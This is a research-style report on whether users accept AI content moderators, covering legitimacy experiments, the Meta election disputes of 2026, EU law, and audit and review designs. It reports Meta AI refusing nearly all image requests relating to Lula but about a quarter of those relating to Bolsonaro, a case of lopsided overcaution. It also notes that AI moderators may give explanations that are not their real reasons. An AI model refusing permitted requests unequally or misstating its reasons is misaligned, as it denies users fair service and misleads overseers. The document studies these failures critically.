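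With a text box, agreement that the form let people fully express their objections rose from 4.94 to 5.67. Showing guidelines with examples raised perceived transparency from 5.15 to 5.44. No design reliably changed perceived consistency, which stayed between about 5.5 and 5.6. Participants were rating whether the platform would treat reports alike regardless of who sent them, and a form can't provide much evidence about that. Some participants asked to see similar posts that others had reported and what the reviewers had decided.

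The text box result is encouraging for platforms, but it also shows a weakness in perceived fairness as a goal. The platform was simulated, and no moderator would act on what people wrote. A real platform could get the same improvement from a box that nobody reads, at least until users noticed that their comments had no effect.

### Why users can't see whether enforcement is consistent

People who work in moderation also value consistency, though they don't think it is enough. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on workshops held in 2022 with 33 professionals from technology companies, universities and civil society groups. Participants agreed that platforms should enforce rules consistently and explain their decisions, and said that transparency and accountability encourage people to comply even with decisions they dislike. They also thought that moderation should consider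 context and that truly neutral governance was impossible. Consistency and attention to context can conflict, because a moderator that considers context may treat two similar-looking posts differently for a good reason that other users can't see.

The workshops are useful evidence of what practitioners value, but they don't independently confirm Tyler's theory, because Blackwell recruited mainly through existing contacts and one participant, Matthew Katsaros, led the Twitter survey.

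Users have far less information about consistency than these professionals do. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues describe, in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, how enforcement seems arbitrary to people who lose an account without explanation or watch others break the rules. The conservatives on Ravelry also objected that moderators had left up comparable posts by others. Such complaints may be accurate, but they rest on a badly skewed sample, because removed posts usually disappear from view while the ones a moderator misses stay up.

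Suppose an even-handed moderator removes 80% of rule-breaking posts from each side before other users see them. One user has a post removed, and without moderation, ten rule-breaking posts by opponents would have appeared in that user's feed. The chance that at least one of the ten stays up is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and to the user it would look like proof of a double standard.

If the moderator is biased and removes 80% of the violations on the user's side but only 60% of those on the other, the chance of seeing at least one opponent's violation rises to about 99%, a difference the user would hardly notice. On average, four of the ten posts stay up instead of two, but the user doesn't know there were ten. Another user, whose feed would have contained only one such post, has a 60% chance of seeing none and may conclude that the biased moderator is fair.

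Political loyalties probably make the sample of removals that users see less representative. Users are likely to hear about removals through people they follow, who may mostly share their politics. They may also think an opponent's permitted insult is as bad as their own prohibited one. The low score for "treats everyone the same" in the Twitter survey is therefore good evidence that rule-breakers distrusted Twitter's consistency, but weak evidence that enforcement was actually unequal.

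Making an AI moderator more symmetric might therefore do little for its reputation. Catching more violations would do more. If the even-handed moderator removed 99% of violations, the user's chance of seeing an opponent's violation would fall from 89% to about 10%. But a moderator that catches more violations may also remove more innocent posts, and the people who wrote them would have a better reason to feel unfairly treated. Showing users comparable removals from the other side would address the skewed sample more directly, although a biased platform could choose examples that made it look fair.

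## Do people accept an AI as a moderator?

Even a fair procedure may not satisfy people who object to a machine making the decision. Researchers have tested this by describing moderation decisions to people and varying who supposedly made them. They usually called the automated moderator "an algorithm" or "AI", and appear never to have told participants that it was a language model applying a written policy. The results therefore show how people react to automated moderation in general, but only indirectly how they would react to this kind of AI moderator.

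### Facebook users judge four kinds of moderator

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, surveyed 93 American Facebook users, split fairly evenly among liberals, conservatives and independents. Each person saw four contested posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers chose each decision at random and randomly attributed it to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of six experts or a "digital jury" of six randomly selected users. They told participants that Facebook's engineers had trained the algorithm on examples of violations, which makes it an older type of classifier rather than an AI moderator.

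For each decision, participants answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 5: how satisfied they were with the way the moderator had handled the case, whether it could be trusted, whether it could be fair and impartial, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The sum of the answers, from 5 to 25, measured perceived legitimacy.

Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 points higher than juries. The experts and the jurors had both supposedly discussed the post and reached a unanimous decision, so group discussion doesn't explain why the experts scored higher than the jurors.

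Platforms that adopt AI moderators mostly use them to replace contractors, not expert panels. The algorithm scored 0.78 points below the contractor, with a standard error of 0.60, so the experiment can't show whether people would mind that change. Experts scored 1.02 points above contractors, but that difference could also be due to chance. Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), a policy brief by the same researchers, nevertheless lists contractors among the moderators that participants found less legitimate than experts.

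### Do people think algorithms are impartial?

At the end of the survey, participants compared the four moderators. Of those who answered, 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial and 28% chose the experts. Opinion on trust was split, with 30% trusting the algorithm most and 34% trusting it least. The researchers concluded that impartiality and perceived legitimacy are clearly distinct.

The ratings of individual decisions make this less clear. When participants rated whether each moderator "can be fair and impartial", the algorithm scored lowest of the four, 0.40 points below the experts on a five-point scale. Pan and colleagues suggest that people may answer differently when they rate one moderator alone than when they compare several. The wording could also matter, because the question combined fairness with impartiality. A moderator that treats both parties' jokes as threats is impartial,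 but many people would call it unfair.

The gap between impartiality and legitimacy depends on how the researchers asked about impartiality. Still, the direct comparison suggests that many people can believe a machine is impartial without wanting it in charge.

### What if everyone dislikes the decision?

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger experiment on who should decide whether online content is "harmfully misleading". They ran it with 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023. The researchers told participants to suppose that they disagreed with the decision, since an authority's legitimacy matters most to people who dislike its decisions. Participants answered similar questions about the moderators, this time on a scale from 1 to 7.

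| Moderator | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.61 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

These figures are for groups that don't discuss their decisions and for laypeople who haven't passed any test. The algorithm did only 0.19 points better than a coin flip, but participants were told nothing about it except that it was a "computer algorithm", while they knew each jury's size, its members' qualifications and whether they talked to each other. The experiment also left out paid contractors, so it lacks the comparison that matters most for Meta's change.

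Laypeople could match the experts. A nationally representative jury of 30 people who had passed a test of news knowledge and discussed the content scored 4.21. Increasing the jury to 3,000 brought no further benefit.

Democrats and Republicans differed mainly in their views of experts. Republicans rated every kind of expert panel lower than Democrats did, although they still preferred subject experts to a basic jury of laypeople. They rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the opposite and independents rated the two about equally. The two parties rated the algorithm, the coin flip and the company head similarly, so Republicans' distrust of experts didn't make them noticeably more favorable to the algorithm.

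### Does a right to contest the decision help?

Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023) argue in *Online Content Moderation* that justice doesn't necessarily need a human face. They review the research and conclude that platforms can give automated decisions the features that make a procedure feel fair, such as an explanation and a chance to be heard. This seems right as far as design goes, since software can send a polite explanation and accept a reply. It's harder to know whether people will feel heard when they suspect that no person will read their reply.

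*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports a preregistered experiment that surveyed TikTok users, 304 in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan, about morally, emotionally and politically charged content. The researchers varied who made the moderation decision (an algorithm, a human moderator, a government agency or a civil society organisation), whether users could contest it, and whether it matched the participant's own preference.

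In both countries, perceived legitimacy rose most consistently when the decision matched the participant's preference. Who moderated and whether participants could contest the decision had little effect on their own, with marginal benefits only in Indonesia. But perceived legitimacy was highest when an algorithm made a decision that participants liked and could contest, and it dropped significantly when they could contest an algorithm's decision but disliked it.

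That result casts doubt on the idea that an appeal button will console people who disagree with a decision. One possible explanation is that offering an appeal suggests the platform doubts its own algorithm, which people may overlook when they agree with the decision. The result could also be due to chance. Four moderators, two appeal conditions and two outcomes make 16 combinations, so if each person judged one case, there would be only about 19 people per combination in each country. The participants also only read about a right to contest, and someone who appeals and gets a post restored might feel quite differently about the algorithm.

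Other experiments suggest that people prefer a human moderator, at least in some settings. In *Tackling (misleading) incivility online*, Wiesner (2026) asked 572 Austrian internet users about scenarios that varied the moderator, the type of comment, the response to it and whether the user got an explanation. Participants accepted moderation by humans more than moderation by AI. They also generally preferred deletion for insults but milder responses, such as counterspeech, for misinformation. If a real platform's AI deletes posts that people would rather see answered, some of their apparent resistance to AI might be resistance to deletion.

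### Who decided, how, and whether people liked it

The experiments used different scales, so the table below gives each effect as a share of the full range of the scale.

| Experiment | Who decided | How they decided | Whether people liked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 9% (experts rather than an algorithm) | Not varied separately | 37% (from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement) |
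| Martel and colleagues | 20% (experts rather than an algorithm) | 3% (letting experts discuss); 13% (a larger, tested lay jury that discusses) | Not varied, since everyone supposed they disagreed |
| TikTok users | Little effect | Little effect on its own | Most consistent effect |

In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agreeing with the decision affected its perceived legitimacy about four times as much as replacing the algorithm with experts did. Participants said how strongly they thought each post should come down before they saw the decision, so they couldn't adjust their preferences to fit the outcome.

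The comparison exaggerates the importance of the result, though, because it sets the largest possible difference in opinion against a single change of moderator. One step on the five-point opinion scale made a difference of 1.87 points, almost the same as replacing the algorithm with experts. The legitimacy score also included satisfaction with the decision, which is close to asking whether people agreed with it. Leaving that question out lowers the ratio from about four to about three. The researchers also chose posts that people strongly disagreed about, so the result could matter more than it would for ordinary spam.

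The Twitter survey in the previous section seems to contradict this, because how users were treated mattered more there than whether they agreed with the decision. But people who were angry about having to delete a tweet could have rated Twitter lower on every question. Pan and colleagues assigned the outcome at random, which makes their estimate of its effect more trustworthy. However, their participants learned about each procedure from two or three sentences, while the Twitter users had gone through one, so the experiment probably understates how much a procedure can matter to someone who experiences it.

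A platform can't give both sides of a political dispute the result they want, but it can choose the moderator and the procedure without favouring anyone. These choices seem to affect perceived legitimacy less than the result does.

### Users can agree with an AI without accepting it

If acceptance depends heavily on whether people like the result, an AI could gain it by making decisions that match users' own judgments. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared the decisions of users, an AI system and professional moderators on real comments from the news site AOL. The 863 users judged ten comments that involved violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content or the exposure of private information. They agreed with the AI 64.7% of the time and with the professionals 54.3% of the time.

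The AI's lead over the professionals is only weak evidence in favor of AI moderation. They disagreed on only four of the ten comments, so the whole gap of 10.4 percentage points comes from those four, and users split almost evenly on one of them. With 863 people, the result is precise for these ten comments, but another ten could easily give a different result.

Users were also fairly permissive, wanting to leave up 66.1% of the comments. A system that published everything would have agreed with them slightly more often than the AI did. The AI was lenient too, publishing seven of the ten comments at first, while the professionals approved five. The AI made only the first decision, and a person would then check the comments it published.

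Participants didn't know what the AI or the professionals had decided, so the study measures agreement, not legitimacy. Barnoy also warns that closer agreement with users doesn't make AI moderation more legitimate or more accurate.

For 35% of their decisions to leave a comment up, users chose the reason that it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. A moderator could therefore convince these users that a comment broke a rule without convincing them that it should be removed.

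### No agenda, or no understanding of context?

Many people expect users to trust an AI moderator because it has no political motives, while many others expect users to reject it because it misses context, such as irony or a shared joke.

In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, 46 participants called the algorithm the most impartial moderator, and 24 of them said that it doesn't apply beliefs or an agenda of its own. Of the 30 who trusted it least, 15 said that it lacks human ways of thinking and 12 said that it generally performs badly. Some of its supporters set conditions, such as a fair design or the option to appeal to a human.

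Lacking a political motive isn't enough for people to accept a moderator. A coin flip has no such motive and treats both sides the same on average, yet it came last in the ratings that Martel and colleagues collected. But a coin flip also can't distinguish false claims from true ones, so the Republicans in that experiment, who doubted experts more than Democrats did, are a better test. If suspicion of human bias drew people to machines, Republicans should have rated the algorithm higher than Democrats did, but the two parties' ratings were similar.

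The prediction about context fits the low ratings better, though the evidence for it is mostly people's own explanations, which they may have thought up afterwards. In Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, the researcher Ozanne describes a related pattern. When people are unsure about a decision, they question it more if an AI made it than if a person or an unnamed moderator did. This suggests that people may accept an AI's decision on a plain threat but not on the school board post about rats, where the rule is ambiguous.

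Both predictions can be right, for different people or for the same person at different moments. Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences reports an experiment on hateful and suicidal content in which people trusted the AI more if they thought of machines' accuracy and objectivity, and less if they thought of machines' inability to judge nuances in language. Letting users help the AI decide what was harmful also seemed to increase trust.

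Language models may have weakened both reasons since Pan and colleagues ran their survey. People who have used a recent chatbot have seen that software can follow a joke, so they may be less likely to object that AI misses context. But many people now also think that chatbots have political opinions, and, as noted earlier, both Republicans and Democrats have perceived a left-leaning slant in them. People might no longer consider an AI moderator built on the same technology as neutral as they considered "an algorithm".

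A direct test would vary how much context a post needs and how much is at stake between the parties. If people value machines for having no agenda, acceptance of an AI moderator, relative to a human, should be highest for partisan posts whose meaning is plain. If they reject machines for missing context, it should be lowest for ironic posts, political or not.

### When people lose their own posts

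Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging hypothetical decisions or decisions about strangers' posts. Pan and colleagues chose to study bystanders, reasoning that an institution's legitimacy depends on what the public thinks of it and that most users never get into a moderation dispute. But someone whose post has just been removed has more at stake and knows what they meant by the post. They could care more than a bystander does about both the result and whether a person read the post.

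Zhou and colleagues provide the best large-scale evidence on how people react when their own content is removed, using the Reddit data described in the previous section. They compared removals by bots, by moderators' personal accounts and by shared "modteam" accounts. After a bot removal, users were an estimated 4.5 percentage points more likely to comply than after a removal by a personal account, and 7.8 points more likely than after a removal by a shared account. They were also less likely to cut back sharply on posting. The researchers think people take a bot's decision less personally because it looks like the routine application of a rule.

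That is roughly the opposite of what the surveys would suggest, but the two groups of removals differed. More than half of the bots' explanations concerned account problems, such as an account that was too new or had too little "karma" (Reddit's score for users' contributions), compared with about 15% of explanations from personal accounts. People whose posts were removed because their accounts were new had no reason to feel that anyone had judged their opinions, and they could wait and post again. The bots' advantage persisted within each broad type of violation and was larger for harmful or illegal content. Even there, bots may have handled the more obvious cases and left the arguable ones to people.

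Zhou and colleagues also identified bots by searching usernames for "bot" or "auto", and many Reddit bots follow simple fixed rules. The study is some evidence that automated enforcement doesn't necessarily drive people away, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond to a language model that interprets their words and decides that a political complaint is dehumanising.

A platform could settle much of this with an experiment on real removals. It could have both an AI moderator and a person review each post, keep only the cases where they agree, and randomly tell the author about one review or the other. Every notice would be true, and any difference in appeals, later violations or perceived legitimacy would come from who the author believed had made the decision. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

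### Would proof of symmetry persuade the losing side?

No published study appears to show that people whose side lost see a moderator as more legitimate after seeing evidence that it treats both sides the same. Researchers have asked people whether they think a moderator is impartial, but do not appear to have shown them an audit of mirrored pairs and measured whether their opinion changed.

The closest evidence comes from the politically balanced jury in the experiment by Martel and colleagues. Among people who imagined disagreeing with the decision, three politically balanced laypeople scored 0.46 points higher (about 8% of the scale) than three ordinary users of the platform. This is close to the effect of replacing an algorithm with experts in the earlier Facebook survey. But most of the gain may have come from choosing jurors from outside the platform's user base, because a nationally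 representative jury scored almost as high. When the juries were larger, tested and able to confer, the balanced jury had no advantage over the representative one.

A balanced jury also gives a vote to someone from each person's own side, which a symmetric AI moderator can't do. People may value this representation more than equal treatment. Participants also couldn't tell from the jury's balance whether it had treated similar posts alike, since three balanced jurors could still decide them differently.

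Evidence of bias seems to affect how people react to language models. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 participants, found that models were less able to talk people out of misconceptions when people believed the models were politically biased. But persuading someone is a different task from moderating their post, and the finding doesn't imply that evidence of fairness would have an equally large positive effect. Someone who already assumes that a moderator is biased may dismiss a reassuring audit as the platform's propaganda.

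To test this properly, researchers would need to show people a removal that went against their side and randomly assign the evidence that accompanies it. Some participants could see the asymmetry figure from an independent audit, others a matching post from the opposing side that the moderator had also removed, and others no evidence. The matching post might be more convincing than the figure because people could judge the comparison for themselves. The experiment should also include a moderator with a poor audit result, to check that people trust it less when the evidence warrants it.

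## How can unequal enforcement be found and corrected on a live platform?

Someone has to be able to collect evidence that a moderator treats both sides alike before it can persuade anyone. Three disputes over Meta's platforms in autumn 2026 show how hard this is for outsiders, even with a court's help.

### Brazil's presidential run-off

Brazil held a run-off on 25 October 2026 between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. *On Eve of Vote, Brazil’s Federal Prosecution Office Demands Answers from Meta* (Martins, 2026) lists what went wrong in the weeks before. Meta took down the page of a media outlet that had made a viral video about scandals surrounding Bolsonaro, and temporarily blocked Lula's campaign page from running political ads. Its AI agent stopped making images in support of Lula but still made images of Bolsonaro.

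Lula's campaign accused Meta before the Superior Electoral Court of favouring Bolsonaro. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) describes some of the evidence. Meta's automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Bolsonaro. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo also reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts faced restrictions compared with Bolsonaro's.

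On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later it found Meta's first answer insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove it had complied. According to MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court* (2026), the daily fine would double if Meta failed.

Meta denied any bias and blamed technical problems. *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026) reports that the company also promised human review within two hours of any automatic block on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts. This was one of 17 measures in Meta's filing, according to a Reuters report that Wallace cites. The court had issued 17 orders, so the measures were probably Meta's responses to them. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had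 treated it unfairly too.

Electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta hadn't fully complied, partly because it hadn't explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. They also argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's technical explanation. But a technical fault can easily be one-sided, for example if someone adds one candidate's name to a filter and forgets the other's. Different errors are evidence of unequal treatment, which the court had forbidden, but not of a motive.

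Lula won with 51.8% of the valid votes. On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, charging 500,000 a day for three days and a million a day for six. The court reviewed each order in its ruling, TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). It found that Meta had lifted the mistaken restrictions on the Lula campaign's ad account and made up for paid promotion it had failed to deliver. Meta had acted late on other orders, including one to finish investigating 255 allegedly inauthentic profiles. The company had offered only general assurances of equal treatment in response to the central accusation, that it had limited the reach of one side's posts.

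The court didn't find that Meta had intended to favour anyone. It said such a finding would require robust proof, which a fast procedure with no expert examination couldn't provide. Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*, adds that the judges kept the technical documents about Meta's algorithms secret. Lula's campaign could read other documents, some only at the court and without taking copies.

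The clearest figures in the ruling concern Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Before Meta made corrections, the chatbot refused 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro and 98.1% of requests relating to Lula. These were refusals to create images, not removals of users' posts. The requests weren't matched, so people may have asked for different kinds of images for each candidate, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 73 percentage points. Even a test with 20 matched requests for each candidate would probably have revealed the gap, because at those rates the chatbot would refuse about five for Bolsonaro and nearly all for Lula.

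### A protest account and a Senate campaign

No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, lost its Instagram account for about 90 minutes on 17 October, during a national day of action that encouraged early voting. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, reports that the account went down at around 1:30 p.m. and that organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m. Meta called the suspension an error and said that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting can trigger its automated systems. The next day, according to Wallace, Meta spokesman Andy Stone gave a different cause, saying that the company's network security systems had detected a tool that used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to read profiles and posts.

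Both explanations concern the account's behaviour rather than anything it said. A trigger like this can affect political groups at the worst time even if it is not based on politics, because they are most active on the days that matter most to them. Outsiders can't check whether the threshold is the same for everyone, but if it is, a conservative group holding a day of action should reach it too.

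Ten days later, Meta suspended "Latinos Con Angie", an Instagram account that Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for a US Senate seat in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the account disappeared while her campaign was posting from a rally, a week before the election. The notice cited Meta's rules on "account integrity" and gave Nixon until 25 April 2027 to appeal. The account was back by the next morning, and Meta again blamed an error in its systems.

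The best-known restrictions in all three disputes hurt the left, but this is weak evidence of a general bias against it. Meta makes a great many mistakes, and journalists report the few that affect prominent people. A fair test would need a list of every political account Meta suspended that autumn, which only Meta has.

### Which decisions came from language models?

None of these disputes is a confirmed case of an AI moderator misapplying a written rule to a post.

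| What happened | Meta's explanation | Did a language model judge a post? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta stopped Lula's campaign from running ads | Technical error | Not disclosed |
| Meta AI refused far more image requests relating to Lula | Technical problems | No, a chatbot refused requests |
| Meta suspended the No Kings account | Very frequent activity, then a tool reading profiles and posts | No, by either explanation |
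| Meta suspended "Latinos Con Angie" | Error in its automated systems | Not disclosed |

People often blame the newest technology for decisions that older software made. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes several users who lost their accounts. It also quotes a Meta spokesman, who told the New York Times that Meta's older tools had made the decisions in all five such bans the newspaper asked about. That may well be true, but the users had no way to check.

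The Meta employees' complaints published by the Guardian on 25 November are also hard to connect to particular systems. According to Harrison Dupré's summary, staff said that AI moderation struggles with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and wrongly removes posts. They also said that job cuts had left "skeleton teams", which made mistakes harder to correct. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds that some staff thought opaque AI systems could obscure contentious decisions. Meta called any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation "baseless" and said that its new systems make fewer mistakes than people do.

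The employees and Meta could both be right about errors, because the employees were talking about difficult cases and Meta's figure is an average over all cases, most of which are probably easy. Neither side gave separate figures for left and right.

The bdnews24 article also reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. But such a count also rises when more people learn where to report a takedown, and it doesn't measure how many takedowns were mistakes.

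Outsiders could therefore prove that a restriction had happened, when it began and which rule the notice cited. They could also test public tools. Rosso (2026), in *Meta Ignores Brazilian Court Order to End Bolsonaro Favoritism*, reports that two campaign groups sent the Brazilian court examples of Instagram and WhatsApp tools linking Lula to derogatory content. But outsiders couldn't show what had triggered a suspension, or whether a similar account on the other side would have avoided one.

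### Mirrored audits before every change

Before a platform switches to a new model, rewords a rule or changes a threshold, it could test for unequal treatment by running the same mirrored pairs through the current system and the proposed one. If the asymmetry grew beyond a limit the platform had set in advance, it would delay the change.

Measuring the change in asymmetry between two versions to within 2 points takes about 2,400 pairs, twice as many as for one version. This assumes that each version splits about 12% of pairs, as in the 500-pair example earlier, and that whether one version splits a pair is unrelated to whether the other does. Fewer pairs would be enough if both versions tended to split the same ones. Running 2,400 pairs would be a small job for a platform that judges millions of posts a day.

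The test set will gradually become less useful, because political slang changes and because staff who adjust a prompt until it passes may fix little beyond the model's treatment of those particular sentences. An independent auditor could keep some of the pairs secret and replace them regularly.

An audit of post text alone would have missed the No Kings suspension, because the account's behaviour triggered it. To catch such cases, the platform would need a test copy of its system and mirrored accounts that have the same age, posting rate and software but opposite politics. The size of the gap in Meta AI's refusals suggests that nobody had run even a small paired test on the two Brazilian candidates, or that nobody had acted on the result. According to Wallace, an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, similarly called relying mainly on automated and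 crowdsourced systems in a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

### Records of rules, models and triggers

An audit can find unequal enforcement, but the platform needs good records to explain it. For each decision, the platform could store the versions of the policy, model and prompt, the threshold, what triggered the review, and whether a person took part.

If the platform also keeps old versions of the moderator, it can separate a change in the moderator from a change in what people post. Suppose the flag rate for one side rises from 5% to 8% in the month that a new model arrives. Staff run that side's posts from the new month through the old model, and it flags 7.5% of them. Users' behaviour then accounts for 2.5 points of the rise and the new model for half a point.

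Outsiders could find some unequal enforcement if platforms published the full text of their policies with the date of every change. The published text would still leave out hidden instructions and thresholds, and models don't always follow the policy they are given. Platforms also have a good reason to keep some details private, since a spammer who knew how many posts an hour trigger a suspension would post slightly fewer. They could publish their rules and show the triggers only to an auditor.

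Such a record could have helped settle the No Kings dispute. Meta's explanation changed overnight, which may just mean that its staff had looked into the case further. But nobody outside the company could check either explanation.

### Access for researchers

Researchers need a way to submit mirrored pairs of test posts to the platform's working system without publishing them. They also need random samples of the posts it removed and the posts it left up to measure error rates. Privacy makes these samples harder to get, because removed posts can contain threats, home addresses or intimate images. Researchers may have to work inside a secure system that the platform controls, which makes them dependent on the company they are studying.

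The court in Brazil examined documents but ran no tests. It kept the technical papers sealed to protect Meta's trade secrets. A description of an algorithm is a poor guide to how it treats two similar posts. A researcher who could submit a thousand mirrored pairs of posts would probably learn more about whether the algorithm treats them equally, without seeing any of Meta's code.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law regulating online services, lets approved researchers studying risks to society request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act also makes platforms send their reasons for restricting content to a public database. That database doesn't include the removed posts, so researchers can't use it to check whether similar posts got the same decision.

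### What EU law requires of an AI moderator

Article 14 of the Act requires a platform to explain in clear language what it restricts and how it uses algorithms and human review. The platform must enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. The Act gives no numerical test of objectivity. A large and lasting asymmetry on mirrored pairs would be good evidence that a platform wasn't being objective. A difference in total removals would be much weaker evidence.

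Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules must send the user a notice that gives the facts behind the decision, names the rule, explains why the content breaks it, discloses any use of automated means and describes how to seek redress. The Act doesn't protect a campaign in Florida. But if Nixon's notice gave no reason more specific than that her account or its activity broke the rules on account integrity, a similar notice in the EU probably wouldn't meet these requirements, because it gives no facts.

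A detailed notice wouldn't reveal unequal treatment either. Article 17 doesn't require the platform to say how it treated comparable posts, and an AI moderator's explanation may not give the real reason for its decision.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule doesn't cover first decisions, so an AI moderator can remove a post without human involvement. The Act doesn't say how much the staff must do. A reviewer who approved the model's recommendation every few seconds might satisfy the wording but would hardly serve its purpose.

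One of Constantin's cases may test this rule. Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal, lost accounts with nearly a million followers after Meta accused them of fraud. Constantin reports that an automated appeal process rejected Hanson a week later, and that Meta told her she couldn't request another review. That decision is hard to reconcile with Article 20 if no person took part in it.

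Under Article 21, a user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. This process could help someone like Hanson, who wants a business back, far more than a candidate with a week left before an election. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

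### Human review and appeals

Constantin reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The cost of human review depends mostly on how many decisions people check. Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts a day and a reviewer can carefully judge 200 a day. Checking every removal would take 50,000 reviewers, while checking only appeals would take 1,000 if users appealed 2% of removals.

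Appeals correct only the mistakes that somebody contests, and one side may contest more of them. Suppose an even-handed moderator wrongly removes 100 posts from each side. One side's users appeal 40 removals and the other's appeal 10, and reviewers restore 90% of each group. That leaves 64 wrongful removals on one side and 91 on the other, although neither the moderator nor the reviewers were biased. To find the remaining mistakes, reviewers should also check a random sample of decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.

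Reviewers can add their own political lean, as the volunteer moderators on Reddit did. They may also defer to the AI moderator if they see its decision first. The platform can hide that decision and test the reviewers the same way it tests the model, by slipping mirrored posts into their queue.

Speed matters greatly in an election. Meta's two-hour limit in Brazil would have made little difference to No Kings, because its account was visible again after about 90 minutes. The Brazilian court also found that Meta had only partly complied with its order on human review.

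A platform could require a person to approve any suspension of a candidate's or campaign group's account during the last weeks of a campaign. But when an account really is dangerous, waiting for approval could prolong the harm, for example by giving hackers more time to use a candidate's account. Hackers had seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, before Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. The platform could instead block new posts at once, leave the account visible and have a person decide within minutes whether to suspend it. It would also have to decide who counts as a campaign group, and small local groups could easily miss out on the protection.

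### Automating only where the rules are clear

O'Herlihy and Català propose a "governance gate" to save human time for unclear cases. It would allow automated enforcement in a Reddit community only if the moderating model's defensibility index there was at least 90% and its ambiguity index at most 15%, based on at least 25 decisions. People would handle the other communities.

The gate was tested on 109,186 past decisions from 270 communities. Those that passed accounted for 78.6% of the decisions. Reddit hasn't deployed the gate, so nobody knows how users or moderators would react to it.

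According to the paper, the gate reduces the share of indefensible decisions from 5.66% to 2.72%, which it calls a 64.9% reduction, but the fall between those two numbers is only 52%. The 64.9% probably measures the fall in the total number of indefensible automated decisions. The paper compares lenient, standard and strict gates, and for each one, multiplying the share of indefensible decisions by the gate's coverage and comparing the result with an assumed starting point of about 6.09% gives the stated reduction. Part of the fall in the total comes from automating less, since a gate that excluded a fifth of decisions at random would reduce the total by about a fifth.

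Even the 52% may be too high, because the researchers seem to have picked the communities and measured the improvement on the same decisions. A small community could also meet the ambiguity limit by luck. If the rules really left 25% of its decisions open, it would have about a 10% chance of meeting the limit in a sample of 25 decisions.

Unclear rules were a bigger obstacle than indefensible decisions. Raising the required defensibility index from 85% to 90% excluded no additional communities. In a group of 65 communities, the model's decisions were 92.2% defensible on average, but the ambiguity index averaged 23.0%. These communities might pass the gate with clearer rules, but probably not with a better model.

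The gate would limit how much political bias automated decisions could have, but it wouldn't test for that bias. By the same rough calculation as for AskReddit's rules, the 15% limit would still allow an asymmetry of up to 15 points. The people moderating the remaining communities could also be biased. Applying the gate to whole communities is also rather crude, since a cooking group can have a fierce argument about immigration. Facebook might do better to apply it to each rule and topic. It could automate enforcement of the spam ban and send close calls under a rule like 4.2 to people until the rule's wording was clearer.

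### When the auditor is also a model

The governance gate relies on a language model auditor to judge which decisions are defensible, so it would work less well if the auditor made the same mistakes as the moderator. Suppose a moderator makes 60 wrong decisions. An unrelated auditor that misses 20% of them would miss 12. An auditor that makes the same mistake as the moderator in half of the cases would miss those 30 and 20% of the other 30, for a total of 36. Using a model from another company should help, though models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

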